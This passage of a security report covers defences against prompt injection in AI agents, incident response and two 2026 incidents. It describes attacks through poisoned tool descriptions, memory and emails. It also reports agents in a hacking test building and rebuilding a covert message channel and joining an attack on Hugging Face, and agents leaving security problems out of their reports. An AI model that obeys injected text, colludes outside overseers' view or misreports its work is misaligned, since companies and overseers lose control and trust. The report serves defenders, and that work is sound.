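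CaMeL, an earlier design by Debenedetti and colleagues, goes further. Its main model writes a program for the task without reading untrusted data directly (Garby, Gordon and Sands, *The LLMbda Calculus*, 2026). The software runs the program, tracks the labels and checks the rules. An injected email may change the data the program handles, but it normally can't add a step such as a bank transfer.

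### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks in office work, travel, banking and the chat program Slack. Without rules, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent. With the rules on, none succeeded against either the ordinary agent or FIDES. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed using OpenAI's GPT-4o when not under attack.

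| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Adding rules to an ordinary agent made it fail most of the banking and Slack tasks. FIDES recovered some of them, but it did worse on travel, where the rules blocked little and GPT-4o had trouble working with variables. With o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks. Newer models may therefore complete more of the tasks, but they can't complete those the rules forbid.

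Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL with newer models on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. With GPT-5.2, it completed 32 of 48 runs with its rules off and 18 with them on. With MiMo-v2.5, it completed 34 with them off and 18 with them on. These figures are imprecise because there were only 16 different tasks, but the drop is large for both models. They also cite TypeGuard, which completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks before its developers turned on similar rules and 8 afterward.

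The rules blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but CaMeL resisted nearly all attacks even with the rules off. Without them, only 1 of 240 attacks succeeded with GPT-5.2, and 4 of 382 with MiMo-v2.5. In about two thirds of the task and attack pairs, the attack needed an action that a program written for the user's task would never contain. On this test, separating the planning from the untrusted data provided most of the protection. Adding the rules stopped a few more attacks but reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half.

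Even so, the rules may still be useful. AgentDojo's attacks are older than CaMeL, so nobody wrote them to defeat it, and Nasr and colleagues showed that testing against a fixed set of attacks can greatly overstate how well a defence works. A company might reasonably apply the rules only to agents that handle payments or secrets.

Garby and colleagues also built an agent, Randori, which practises on simulated data before it touches the real account. Its program can mark a particular piece of untrusted data as acceptable for a sensitive step, but it has to do this before it reads any outside data. With its rules on and GPT-5.2 as the model, Randori completed 36 of 48 runs, about as many as CaMeL completed without rules. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and pay the bill in it, and the attacker had replaced the bill.

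The agent did what the user asked, so the rules could only have stopped the payment by forbidding the whole task. When Garby and colleagues removed the option to accept untrusted data, that attack failed, but Randori also completed fewer tasks. Someone still has to check that the bill is genuine.

### What the labels leave open

Information-flow control depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues had to add labels to AgentDojo, and they marked a type of data as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. A real company doesn't know in advance where an attack will appear. It would have to decide who may read each file and which sources to trust, and keep those decisions up to date. The software also has to enforce the labels, which Copilot failed to do during the CW1226324 fault. Labels are harder to track when several agents pass data to one another.

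An attacker can still influence what the quarantined model writes. Costa and colleagues describe an email that makes it return an empty summary. No data leaks, but the manager doesn't learn what was in the morning's messages.

Some leaks reveal a secret without sending it. For example, an injected instruction might make an agent email an outsider only if an account balance is above a certain amount. Even a blank email then reveals that the balance is high. CaMeL blocks the simple version of this leak, but Garby and colleagues found a way around the protection. When a secret determines whether the program changes a value, CaMeL marks the value as secret only if the change happens. FIDES doesn't track this kind of leak, because Costa and colleagues thought preventing it would forbid too many useful tasks.

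Garby and colleagues used the proof checker Lean to prove that secrets in programs written in their own programming language can't affect what an outsider sees, except for whether the program finishes. The proof assumes that the company has labelled its data correctly and that each tool checks the labels.

In the example of the supplier's email, no log entry connected the reply with the outside text that caused it. A system that tracks labels could also help the security team by logging each blocked action with the sources behind it, and a SIEM rule could match those fields without interpreting any text. But the banking tests suggest that many blocked actions would come from ordinary work, such as paying a bill from a file, so analysts would again have to sort a few attacks from many harmless alerts.

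## Detecting and containing a compromised agent

Filters miss some hostile instructions, and the rules that would stop most leaks also stop ordinary work. A company that runs AI agents should therefore expect an attacker to take one over occasionally, and it needs a way to detect this and a plan to limit the damage. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project that writes open security guidance, published a guide to this in October 2025, and Microsoft published several shorter ones between March and June 2026.

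### What the response plans tell a responder to do

The March guide covers the AI assistants that employees use, including ones the company never approved. Microsoft sets out five steps: find out which AI tools staff use, monitor prompts and contact with sensitive files, restrict access, investigate and respond, and update the list of approved tools. Its worked example is the link with hidden instructions after the # sign. The worst the assistant can do is write a biased summary, so the response is short. An analyst uses the SIEM to connect the AI activity with the outside address and any files involved, then blocks the tool or reduces its permissions. Published tests of filters like Microsoft's don't support the claim in its table of outcomes that, with the filters in place, hidden instructions "cannot mislead summaries".

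In April, Microsoft published advice for people who manage incidents. One person must be in command, though not necessarily the best technical expert. Staff should be able to raise an alarm early without fear of blame, and the company should say what it knows and what it only suspects. Responders should give priority to stopping the harm, for instance by disabling a feature or limiting access, and investigate at the same time.

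Microsoft's June guide is for investigators of Copilot and Azure AI, its service for companies that build their own AI applications. Microsoft tells them to establish who used the system, when and through which service, then what data it reached, before they judge the alerts. According to TechInformed, when Copilot flags an attempt to get around the model's rules, the guide treats it as a possible attack, not a confirmed one. More than 50 Copilot events by one user in an hour deserve a check, although heavy users and automated jobs can also exceed that number. For Azure AI, investigators look for an alert that a model's reply contained a credential, followed within an hour by someone listing access keys or changing a deployment. That sequence may mean a thief is using the credential.

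CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) covers the whole process, from log fields to staff roles. It includes playbooks in a machine-readable format, so that software can carry out some of the steps. The prompt injection playbook begins by scanning user input, retrieved documents and the agent's configuration for known attack templates. If nothing matches, the playbook ends. If something does, the next step depends on where the text was:

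- In the user's input, responders suspend the session and a person reviews the prompts.
- In a retrieved document, they apply stricter checks or remove the text.
- In the agent's configuration, they take the agent offline.

In all three cases they then alert the security team and record the incident.

This playbook has the same weakness as signatures, since an email worded like EchoLeak's would probably match no template. Its branch for retrieved documents cleans up the document but has no step for checking whether the agent has already obeyed it. CoSAI's general advice on containment is better because it includes disabling an agent's tools and checking its permissions.

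| Plan | Written for | What starts the response | First action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, March 2026 | Teams overseeing employees' AI assistants | Odd AI output or activity near sensitive files | Block the tool or reduce its permissions |
| Microsoft, April 2026 | Managers of any AI incident | User reports, unusual output, changes in classifier scores | Stop the harm and investigate in parallel |
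| Microsoft, June 2026 | Investigators of Copilot and Azure AI | An alert or a suspicious pattern of use | Establish who, when and which service |
| CoSAI's prompt injection playbook | Security operations staff | A match with a known attack template | Suspend the session, filter the document or disable the agent |

CoSAI and Microsoft also disagree about timing. CoSAI wants forensic copies before containment, while Microsoft wants containment before investigation. Responders can mostly resolve this conflict by separating the steps that destroy evidence from those that don't. They can revoke an agent's permission to send email immediately, since that destroys no evidence. Resetting the agent's memory, which CoSAI lists as a form of containment, should wait until they have copied it.

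Sources disagree less about how much of the old practice survives. In a post about its framework, CoSAI (2025) argues that traditional playbooks were not designed for these threats, but it still organises its own around NIST's incident response process. Microsoft says in its April post that most of the fundamentals hold. Microsoft's *Create AI Incident Response Playbooks in Sentinel* adds that standard playbooks lack actions an AI incident needs, such as revoking an agent's credentials or retrieving its full history of prompts and replies. These positions are compatible, because a good incident team already knows how to put someone in charge, limit the damage and keep records, but may not know where an agent stores its memory or who can switch off its tools. It should find out before the agent goes into service.

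### Signals from actions instead of wording

A detection rule can ignore the attacker's text and look at what the agent does, even when each action is permitted.

In a post of 30 June, Microsoft (2026) gives the example of a finance team's agent that answers questions about suppliers and uses an outside service to check their bank details. The agent reaches the service through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to tools. Each MCP tool has a description that the model reads to learn when and how to use it. Someone changes the description of the bank-details tool, adding an instruction to collect the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach a summary to the request, supposedly to help detect fraud.

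An employee then asks a routine question about one supplier. The agent reads the invoices, which the employee is allowed to see, and sends the summary to a service the company has approved. The service returns a plausible answer and passes the invoices to the attacker. This may not trigger an alert in a default configuration.

The actions look suspicious only in combination. A question about one supplier led to thirty invoices, and the request to the service contained an extra field. Microsoft recommends recording an agent's normal behaviour in the SIEM and raising alerts for new destinations, additional fields and unusual queries. Its security software also has detections named after actions, including "secret leakage", "suspicious knowledge access" and "unsafe tool invocation", according to Verboon, who publishes search queries for that software.

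A company could write its own correlation rule for the sequence that many data thefts share. In plain pseudocode:

```
for each agent session:
    A = the agent reads content from outside the company
    B = after A, it reads a file labelled Confidential
    C = after B, it sends data to an outside destination
        that it has not used in the past 90 days

    if A, B and C all happened:
        raise an alert listing the three log entries
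```

The rule can be applied without interpreting the text, but it requires more fields than many agents record. CoSAI's list of recommended log fields includes only some of what the rule requires.

| Field | Purpose in the rule | In CoSAI's list? |
|---|---|---|
| Session number | Connects the three actions | Yes |
| Time | Puts them in order | Yes |
| Identity of the agent | Selects the right history of destinations | Yes |
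| Documents the agent retrieved | Identifies what it read | Yes |
| Origin of each document | Shows that A came from outside | No |
| Sensitivity label | Shows that B was confidential | No |
| Tool calls, with their contents | Shows where C sent the data | Yes, if the log includes the destination |
| Earlier destinations | Shows that C is new | No, but the SIEM can build this from old entries |

Microsoft's audit records for Copilot already cover the documents and labels. For some AI applications from other companies, Microsoft creates audit records only after the customer turns on a paid feature.

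Plenty of harmless tasks would also trigger the rule:

- A new customer asks for a quote, and the agent consults the confidential price list before replying.
- A supplier asks the agent to send a contract to the supplier's new law firm.
- A job applicant asks about pay, and the agent checks the salary bands.
- The agent reads a conference's submission page, opens an unpublished report and uploads it.

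In a sales department, the rule might fire all day, and nearly all the alerts would be false. The company could exempt replies to the person who sent the outside message, which would remove the alerts for the quote and the job applicant. But an attacker could then ask the agent to send the data in a reply. The rule is more useful for an agent that rarely contacts anyone new, such as one that matches invoices to orders.

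Another option is to hold the message until the user approves it, which Microsoft recommends before an agent shares data externally. Like a filter's warnings, approval requests work only if they are rare.

The rule would also miss several attacks already described. The supplier who asked for competitors' prices was an existing contact, and the finance agent's outside service was on the approved list. In EchoLeak, the data left through a Microsoft address. The rule also requires the steps to happen in a set order, but text that an agent has read normally stays in its prompt. The agent could therefore open the price list first, read the hostile email afterwards and still leak the prices. The company could change the rule to accept A and B in either order, but that would cause more false alarms.

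### Containment, from one session to the whole agent

Once an alert looks real, responders have to choose how much to switch off. The table lists their options from narrowest to widest. The drawbacks and gaps are inferred from how agents usually work.

| Step | What it stops | What it can leave behind | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the session | The current task | The hostile email, saved memory and other sessions | One user has to repeat a task |
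| Remove one tool | One kind of action, such as sending email | Other routes out, such as web requests | Staff do that part of the work |
| Block egress | Outgoing traffic from the agent | Changes inside the company, and traffic from a vendor's own servers | Tasks that need outside services fail |
| Revoke credentials | New access to mail, files and services | Temporary access passes that still work until they expire | Most tasks fail |
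| Freeze queued actions | Scheduled emails, retries and jobs handed to other software | Anything already delivered | Legitimate jobs wait |
| Disable the agent | All new work by the agent | Poisoned memory and altered files, ready for the restart | The whole service stops |

Responders don't have to try these in order. If the agent has scheduled an email, they should freeze the queue immediately, because the mail server may send it even after the session ends. If they know that only one tool is leaking data, removing that tool may be enough.

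*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* recommends broader initial containment for an attack that hides in an agent and waits for a trigger. Responders revoke the agent's credentials, block its outbound traffic, stop automatic forwarding and make shared storage read-only. These steps work even when nobody knows where the hostile instruction is or what activates it. For a customer service agent, that much disruption may be hard to justify based on one uncertain alert.

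Narrow containment also depends on how the company set up the agent. If the agent works under an employee's account, responders can't revoke its credentials without locking the employee out. Microsoft mentions disabling the user as a possible response to its Copilot alerts. Disabling the account makes sense if the user is attacking Copilot, but in an indirect injection the user is a victim, and the hostile document will still be there for the next person. Microsoft's June post on the finance agent recommends giving each agent its own identity, so that responders can block the agent while the employee keeps working.

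### Prompts, retrieved text and memory as evidence

Because investigators may not be able to replay an attack, CoSAI asks companies to keep the system's instructions, the user's prompt, the model's settings and original output, and logs from the tools it used. Investigators also need the retrieved text as the agent saw it, because an attacker can change a web page after the theft.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* lists places that investigators might overlook, including startup prompts, plugins, tool descriptions, search indexes and stored summaries. It recommends recording a hash of each, so investigators can later tell whether anything changed. In the finance example, comparing the old and new tool descriptions would reveal the attack. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) also recommends recording how much autonomy the agent had, both by design and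 in practice. For example, an agent might be designed to require approval for every email, but someone has turned that requirement off.

Copies of documents are less useful if nobody can match them to the agent's references. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026) considers an investigator who has to establish where the account number in an automated payment came from. The agent may cite its source by a reference that has meaning only within that run. If the company keeps the documents but loses the list that links references to documents, the investigator may guess the right source but can't prove it. The paper recommends keeping the list with the documents.

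It also distinguishes a tool log, which can establish what the agent submitted and what came back, from the agent's explanation, which records only what the agent said. Asking the agent why it sent an email produces more model output. If the attacker's text is still in the prompt, it can influence the answer, much as the EchoLeak email caused Copilot to omit that email from its sources.

*Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) measured how often agents left a security problem out of their final reports. In module shadowing, an attacker gives a file the same name as a legitimate software component, so that a program loads the attacker's file by mistake. The attacker's file ran in 62 trials, and the agents mentioned the security problem in 13 of their final reports, or 21 per cent. In one trial, the agent stated that the file had never run, although an independent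 log recorded 19 executions.

In 46 of the 62 trials, the agents wrote at some point that there was a risk, and in 28 they recognised the trick. An investigator can therefore find useful leads in the full transcript that are missing from the final report, but should check them against logs the agent can't edit. These were programming tasks, and the rates may differ for an agent that answers email.

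### Cleaning poisoned memory

Some agents save notes for later sessions, such as a customer's preferred delivery day. An attacker who gets a false note into this memory can influence the agent long after the original email is gone. CoSAI describes research on an attack called MINJA, in which someone with no direct access to the memory asks the agent ordinary-looking questions until it saves a harmful record. In a medical example, the record linked false reasoning about treatment to a patient's number, and the agent later used it to answer other questions.

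*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources on attacks against agents. Of the 34 attacks it classified as poisoning memory or a searchable document store, 31 took effect only when the agent later retrieved the planted text. A scan during the session in which the text was planted could therefore find nothing wrong with the agent's behaviour. The correlation rule would also miss such an attack if the agent read the outside email on Monday and leaked the file on Thursday. To catch it, the rule would have to treat a note based on outside text as outside text.

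CoSAI's playbook for memory attacks has responders block access to the suspicious entries, isolate the session and send a copy of the memory to analysts. The analysts compare the entries with earlier harmless ones, then delete or relabel the bad ones. If the attack has affected the agent's planning, they may also reset the agent. Recognising every bad entry is difficult, since a poisoned note can look like a customer's preference. If each note records the session and document it came from, responders can find everything that derives from a hostile email.

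Without such records, the safer choice is to restore a copy of the memory from before the attack. *Compositional Threat Analysis* takes this approach and recommends using a protected source to rebuild everything an agent can change. The company has to know when the attack began, and it loses the legitimate notes saved since that copy was made.

Cleaning the memory doesn't reverse what the agent has already done. Resetting an agent's message history, for example, leaves every file it wrote in place, as *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) points out. Responders need to check the tool log for changed files, calendar entries, sent messages and mail-forwarding rules, and decide what to do about each.

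### A mail agent, minute by minute

In this invented example, a wholesaler's agent answers routine email in the company's orders mailbox. It has its own identity and can search shared files, send or schedule email, and save notes about customers. An attacker who controls a customer's account emails a request, apparently for an audit. The attacker asks for two discount agreements to be sent, half an hour apart, to an auditor at a new address, and for the auditor to receive copies of all future quotes.

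| Minute | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The agent reads the email |
| 1 | It saves a note about the auditor and opens both agreements, which carry the label Confidential |
| 2 | It sends one agreement and schedules the other for minute 32 |
| 6 | The SIEM runs its regular search, and the correlation rule raises an alert |
| 9 | In another session, the agent reads the note and copies a customer's quote to the auditor |
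| 11 | An analyst sees the alert and phones the head of orders, who has never heard of the auditor |
| 14 | The analyst removes the agent's permission to send email and freezes its queue |
| 16 | The security manager takes command. One responder copies the prompts, retrieved text, tool log and memory, while another searches the log for the auditor's address |
| 22 | The search finds the copied quote |
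| 25 | With the copies complete, the responders end both sessions and block access to the note |
| 31 | The mail team blocks the address for the whole company and moves the hostile email to an evidence folder |
| 45 | The responders delete the note and check every other note the agent has saved since minute 0 |
| 60 | The legal team starts deciding whom to tell about the agreement and the quote |

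After minute 14, the agent can still read email and draft replies, which staff can send themselves after checking the recipients. Ending only the first session would have disrupted less work, but the note would have continued to affect other sessions, and the second agreement would have gone out at minute 32.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *SoK*, propose time to contain as one measure of an agent's security. Containment here took 12 minutes from the first leak, mostly waiting for the search and for an analyst. That would be a good result for a security team, but the first agreement had leaked before there was an alert. Requiring approval for new outside addresses could have stopped that leak if the approver had been suspicious.

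The example also makes detection easier than it might have been. CoSAI's prompt injection playbook might never have started, because a polite request about an audit may match no attack template. The correlation rule would not have fired if the attacker had asked for a reply to the customer's own address. The company would then have depended on an employee noticing a strange message in the sent folder.

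### Repair in three stages, and a watch period

After the immediate danger is over, someone still has to prevent the same attack from working again. Microsoft says it responds in three stages because a change to a model's behaviour is harder to verify than an ordinary patch.

In the first stage, "stop the bleed", responders try to reduce active harm within an hour by blocking known bad inputs, adding filters or restricting access. Over the next 24 hours, they look for wider patterns and extend the protection to related cases. There may be thousands of these cases, so much of this work has to be automated. In the last stage, responders fix the source of the problem, for instance by updating a classifier or adjusting the model, and Microsoft accepts that this takes longer.

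In the wholesaler's case, the security team would block the auditor's address within the first hour. Over the next day, it would search other mailboxes for similar requests and other agents' memories for the same address. Microsoft warns against treating blocklists as a permanent solution, since the attacker can switch to another address. A lasting repair might be to require approval for new recipients and stop the agent from saving instructions it finds in outside email.

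Microsoft also recommends a watch period after each stage, with continued monitoring and tests under varied conditions. The reason is easy to see with a little arithmetic. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that *n* independent tests all fail to reproduce it is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose an attack works 2 per cent of the time and the repair has done nothing. There would still be an 82 per cent chance that ten tests all looked clean. The team would need 149 clean tests to bring that chance below 5 per cent, and those tests would cover only the wording they used. Microsoft doesn't say how long a watch period should last. It would make sense to base the length on how often the agent does the kind of task that went wrong, since a week without incidents is little evidence of a successful repair if the agent handles contracts, for example, only once a month.

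*Compositional Threat Analysis* recommends returning an agent's permissions gradually. Responders replace its credentials, check the rules that limit its tools and run test tasks before restoring its network access and ability to send messages. The wholesaler's agent could at first write only to existing customers, then later to new ones with approval.

### Privacy settings and the forensic record

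Nearly every step of the investigation depends on text that a company may have good reasons not to keep. AI systems often log little, delete records early and remove names from inputs. This protects users but, as Microsoft's April post acknowledges, it also makes it harder to establish what a user saw, what data the model accessed and how the attacker influenced the model.

CoSAI wants companies to log the full text of prompts and replies, with privacy controls, while Copilot's audit records omit that text. A complete log of an agent's work would contain salaries, medical details and customers' complaints, which a thief who reached the log could steal without attacking the agent. With a log that omits the text, the wholesaler would know that its agent read an email and opened two agreements, but not why.

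One possible compromise is to send only metadata to the SIEM and keep the full text for a few weeks in a separate store that two people must open together. An alert would extend the retention period for the affected sessions. This would fail for a poisoned note that took effect three months later, after the store had deleted the original email. Recording each note's source would at least show investigators where it came from.

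Legal holds may not preserve everything either. Collab365's *Microsoft releases guide for collecting Copilot data in eDiscovery searches* reports that they don't cover Copilot's memories, so a responder who places a hold on a mailbox may still lose those memories. Microsoft advises companies to settle these questions before an incident. That is sensible, because lawyers and privacy officers have to agree as well as the security team, and they are unlikely to reach a careful decision 16 minutes into an incident.

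### Little evidence that the plans work

CoSAI recommends discussion exercises every quarter, along with practical drills that test containment and measure response times. Neither CoSAI nor Microsoft appears to have published results from an exercise using its plan. Microsoft says it uses the three-stage approach in its own operations, which is some evidence for the approach, but it gives no figures for how quickly its teams contained incidents or how often repairs failed.

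*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) offers an automated alternative that builds incident response into the agent itself. Each of its rules names a tool, describes an incident in ordinary language and says how to repair it. For example, after running code, the agent checks whether it has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. If so, it deletes the copy, ends the task and writes a new rule to block similar plans in future. In tests on three types of agent, the system detected more than 90 per cent of incidents, and its repairs and new rules each succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time.

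That is promising for accidents, because the agent can act within seconds. It is less reassuring for prompt injection, because the attacker may control the agent that checks for the incident. AIR also looks for incidents after each action, so the agent can delete a misplaced file but can't recall an agreement that has already reached an attacker's inbox.

Researchers have generally written much more about preventing attacks than about what to do afterwards. Truong-Le and colleagues counted 452 safeguards in their 98 sources. They classified 48 as containment, 14 as ways to correct a compromised system and only 2 as recovery. Their two coders agreed on the type of safeguard in 69 per cent of the cases they could compare, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but the imbalance is large. The sources also linked safeguards to particular attacks 660 times, and 382 of those links were untested.

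Real incidents could provide better exercises, if the reports are accurate. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) turns reported incidents into repeatable tests of agents. It corrected 76 of 253 incident records after checking them against primary sources, and found 2 that the sources contradicted. A company can avoid relying on such reports by staging its own incident. It could email its agent a harmless instruction to send a dummy file to a test address, then measure how long the security team takes to notice, stop the agent and find the email that caused the incident.

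## Two incidents of 2026 in which the first containment was not enough

In June 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange Binance found malware on an engineer's laptop, replaced the laptop and changed the engineer's credentials. In October the hackers behind the malware stole about $6.3 billion. In July 2026 OpenAI halted some of its own AI agents that were exchanging messages through a shared file repository. New agents rebuilt this message channel, and about 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

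There is no evidence that either incident began with prompt injection. Binance's attackers used malware, and OpenAI's agents were taking a test of hacking ability set by the company. Both cases are still relevant because responders removed what they had found, but the trouble continued by another route. Responders can make the same mistake after a prompt injection, for instance by ending an agent's session but leaving its saved notes in place.

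### Binance replaces a laptop

Binance published its incident report on 3 November, five days after the theft. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes it at length. Binance calls the three engineers involved A, B and C, the order in which the hackers reached them.

Engineer A worked on the systems behind Binance's wallets, which hold the exchange's cryptocurrency. In June, A clicked a malicious search ad and installed a tampered version of Homebrew, a tool for managing software on Macs. According to Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026), A was trying to set up an AI coding assistant at the time. Binance says it "detected the anomaly, replaced the device, and rotated all related credentials".

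That is close to what Elastic and NIST advise for an infected machine, and the published accounts give no sign that the malware survived. But it couldn't undo what the hackers had already learned about A's work and colleagues.

In September they approached Engineer B on a genuine recruitment site. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes several rounds of interviews for a job at a company that did not exist, including a video call with its supposed chief executive. The interviewers then asked B to download a coding test, which B did on a work computer. The test contained malware that B's security software did not detect. The malware replaced part of a legitimate programming tool and connected to the hackers' server.

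Microsoft's advice to let staff raise an alarm without fear of blame is hard to apply here, because an employee who notices something odd during an interview with another company has an obvious reason not to mention it.

The table shows the rest of the attack. "None reported" means that the press accounts of Binance's report mention no alert at that point, though Binance may have received one.

| Time (UTC) | What the hackers did | What Binance noticed or did |
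|---|---|---|
| June | Infected A's laptop | Detected it, replaced the laptop and changed A's credentials |
| September | Infected B's work computer | None reported |
| 20 October | Used B's computer and an internal AI tool to take over the computers of A and C | None reported |
| 29 October, 17:15 to 19:56 | Logged in to C's computer, used A's stolen credentials and started a malicious script | None reported |
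| 29 October, 20:05 to 20:09 | Moved 233.46 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, out of five wallets | An internal alert about large transfers, at a time not given |
| 29 October, until 23:56 | Moved other currencies, including bitcoin and ether | Suspended withdrawals, had tokens frozen and worked out how to cancel the hackers' authorisations |
| 30 October, 00:10 | | Finished cancelling the authorisation on one wallet |

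Binance gave A a clean computer in June, but in October the hackers took over A's computer again and found a token on it. A token is a piece of data that works like a password, and this one allowed its holder to deploy containers on Binance's systems. Muncaster's account does not say how old the token was. Binance may have overlooked it in June, or A may have received a new one after that because the job required it.

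### What the internal AI tool did

The accounts agree that the hackers reached the AI tool through B's computer on 20 October and used it to take control of A's and C's computers. Binance's report also lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the hackers' techniques.

None of the accounts explains how this worked. The hackers may have typed requests to the tool as if they were B, found credentials stored in it, or exploited a flaw in its software. They may even have planted instructions for it to read, although nobody has reported that. Constantin writes at one point that the hackers used the tool to take control of the wallets, but later in the same article gives a more precise sequence. They used the tool to get into the two developers' systems, and nine days later they used stolen credentials to attack the service that approves transfers.

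Binance would need to narrow the tool's permissions if it accepted any request from a logged-in employee, or stop it from storing other people's credentials if it did so. Binance says it has rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which fits a permissions problem but doesn't prove there was one.

EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year's AI Push* (2026) reports that on 28 November He Yi, Binance's co-chief executive, said the exchange had loosened some staff permissions as it adopted AI during the year and would now limit employees to the information their jobs require. The article does not connect those permissions with the theft.

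The security executive Ori Segal argued in *The Jerusalem Post* in November that Binance's own AI tool was the only new part of the attack, and that none of the other steps needed AI. Segal seems right about the other steps. Michael Barnhart of the security company DTEX told reporters that fake job interviews are a well-known technique. Tampered downloads and stolen tokens are also well known.

It is harder to say how much it mattered that the hackers used an AI tool. Companies already use administrative software that can install programs on every employee's computer, and intruders have long abused it. If Binance's AI tool had similar powers, the hackers might have done just as well with an older product. The AI tool would matter more if it gave an ordinary engineer's account access that no older system did. This can easily happen when a company connects an AI assistant to everything so that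 it will be useful to everyone.

### Nearly four hours of unauthorised transfers

The last unauthorised transfer, of 2,961.9 ether, went through at 23:56, three hours and 51 minutes after the first. In the invented example of the wholesaler's mail agent, containment took 12 minutes.

Binance suspended withdrawals during the attack, but that could not stop all the transfers. The hackers had gained access to the service that signs, or cryptographically approves, transactions. They used it to create authorisations under EIP-7702, an Ethereum feature that lets an account delegate some of its powers to a program on the network. According to Radar Digital, the hackers could then move money without using the exchange's normal withdrawal system.

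While the theft was under way, Binance had to develop a procedure for cancelling the authorisations. The design of its wallets slowed this down. No single key controlled a wallet, which normally makes theft harder but also meant that nobody could cancel everything immediately with one key.

An AI agent can leave similar permissions behind. If a hijacked agent creates a rule that forwards an employee's mail to an outsider, the mail server will keep applying the rule after responders have disabled the agent. Binance's experience suggests working out in advance how to cancel each kind of standing permission and measuring how long the cancellation takes.

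Some of the fastest containment came from Tether and Circle, outside companies that issue digital tokens tied to the dollar and can freeze them. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour* that they froze more than $2.3 billion within an hour of the alarm. By 3 November, about $2.85 billion had been frozen or intercepted, or 45 per cent of what the hackers took, though Radar Digital points out that freezing money does not mean recovering it. A company whose agent has emailed a price list to an outsider has no equivalent, because nobody can undo the disclosure once the outsider has read the list.

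### Earlier chances for an alert

The alert about large transfers was correct, but a great deal of money had gone by the time anyone could act on it. The XRP left in four minutes. A detection rule that runs every five minutes, as Elastic's login rule does, might have run once in that time or not at all. A useful alert had to come earlier, and there appear to be at least two points in the published timeline where one could have. These points are inferred, since Binance has not described its detection rules or logs in detail.

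On 20 October someone used B's access to the AI tool to reach the computers of two wallet engineers. If the tool logged who was using it and which machines it contacted, a first-seen rule could have flagged the new combination of user and machine, but it would also have fired whenever B helped a new colleague.

On 29 October the hackers used A's credentials from C's computer. A correlation rule could look for that:

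```
for each use of a wallet deployment credential:
    owner  = the person the credential belongs to
    device = the computer it was used from

    if device is not assigned to owner:
        hold the deployment
        ask the owner, by phone, whether to continue
```

Applying this rule requires no knowledge of AI or malware. It would be a nuisance in a company where engineers share machines or where automated services use people's credentials. But AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) cites a person familiar with the hack as saying that only a limited number of engineers have direct access to the wallets. The rule should therefore require few phone calls. The hackers were active on C's computer for up to two hours and 41 minutes before they finished setting up the attack, which is long enough to make a call.

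Binance could also have acted on what it learned in June. A tampered download on a wallet engineer's laptop might have been bad luck or the start of a campaign against the wallet team. Even without knowing which, Binance could have kept the case open and applied stricter rules to that team for six months. The team is small, so the extra false alarms would have been tolerable.

This is easier to recommend in hindsight. The FBI attributes the theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean group, though North Korea denies it. Binance says it had detected and prevented 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026, more than one a week, and it could not treat all of them as the start of a five-month operation. It is better to judge a threat by what the attacker could have learned than by how bad the malware looked. Most of the 57 presumably did not reach the laptop of someone who worked on the wallets.

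Binance's first public explanation was also narrower than its later one. ABC News' *Binance estimates security breach impact at $6.3 billion* (2026) reports that on 30 October the exchange said an attacker might have got in through a DevOps engineer's compromised laptop. A is a DevOps engineer, so the laptop was probably A's. Four days later, Binance's explanation involved three engineers, a fake company and the AI tool. If responders had acted only on the first version, they might have replaced A's laptop a second time and left the hackers in control of B's computer.

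### OpenAI halts its agents

The July incident began with an internal test that OpenAI was running on many agents. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* identifies the test as ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well models can attack software.

OpenAI's monitoring flagged agents that were exchanging messages through a shared repository. The alert was accurate, but the people who handled it did not recognize its significance. OpenAI then halted the runs and wiped the repository. New agents rebuilt the channel, and about 700 agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

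Two things could have made the alert hard to interpret. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe systems and try out attacks, so a baseline of normal behaviour is of little use. Programming agents also routinely write to repositories. Neither is a documented cause of the mistake, but an analyst at any company that tests agents this way would face both.

Elastic gives analysts instructions for its login rule. An alert about agents exchanging messages needs instructions too, and few security teams are likely to have written any. A first version might ask the analyst to find out:

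- whether anyone intended these agents to communicate
- what the messages tell the reader to do
- which other agents can read or write to the same place
- whether any of the agents has contacted a system outside the test

If the answer to the first question is no, the company has a reason not to start new agents until someone has answered the others. The pause would be expensive for a company that runs agents all day, but much less expensive than an attack on another company.

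Wiping the repository removed the messages but not the agents' ability to write new ones. The new agents presumably had the same kind of task and therefore the same reasons to cooperate. Wiping can also destroy the evidence an analyst needs to answer the second question, so responders should copy such a store before they clear it.

### Hugging Face reconstructs the attack

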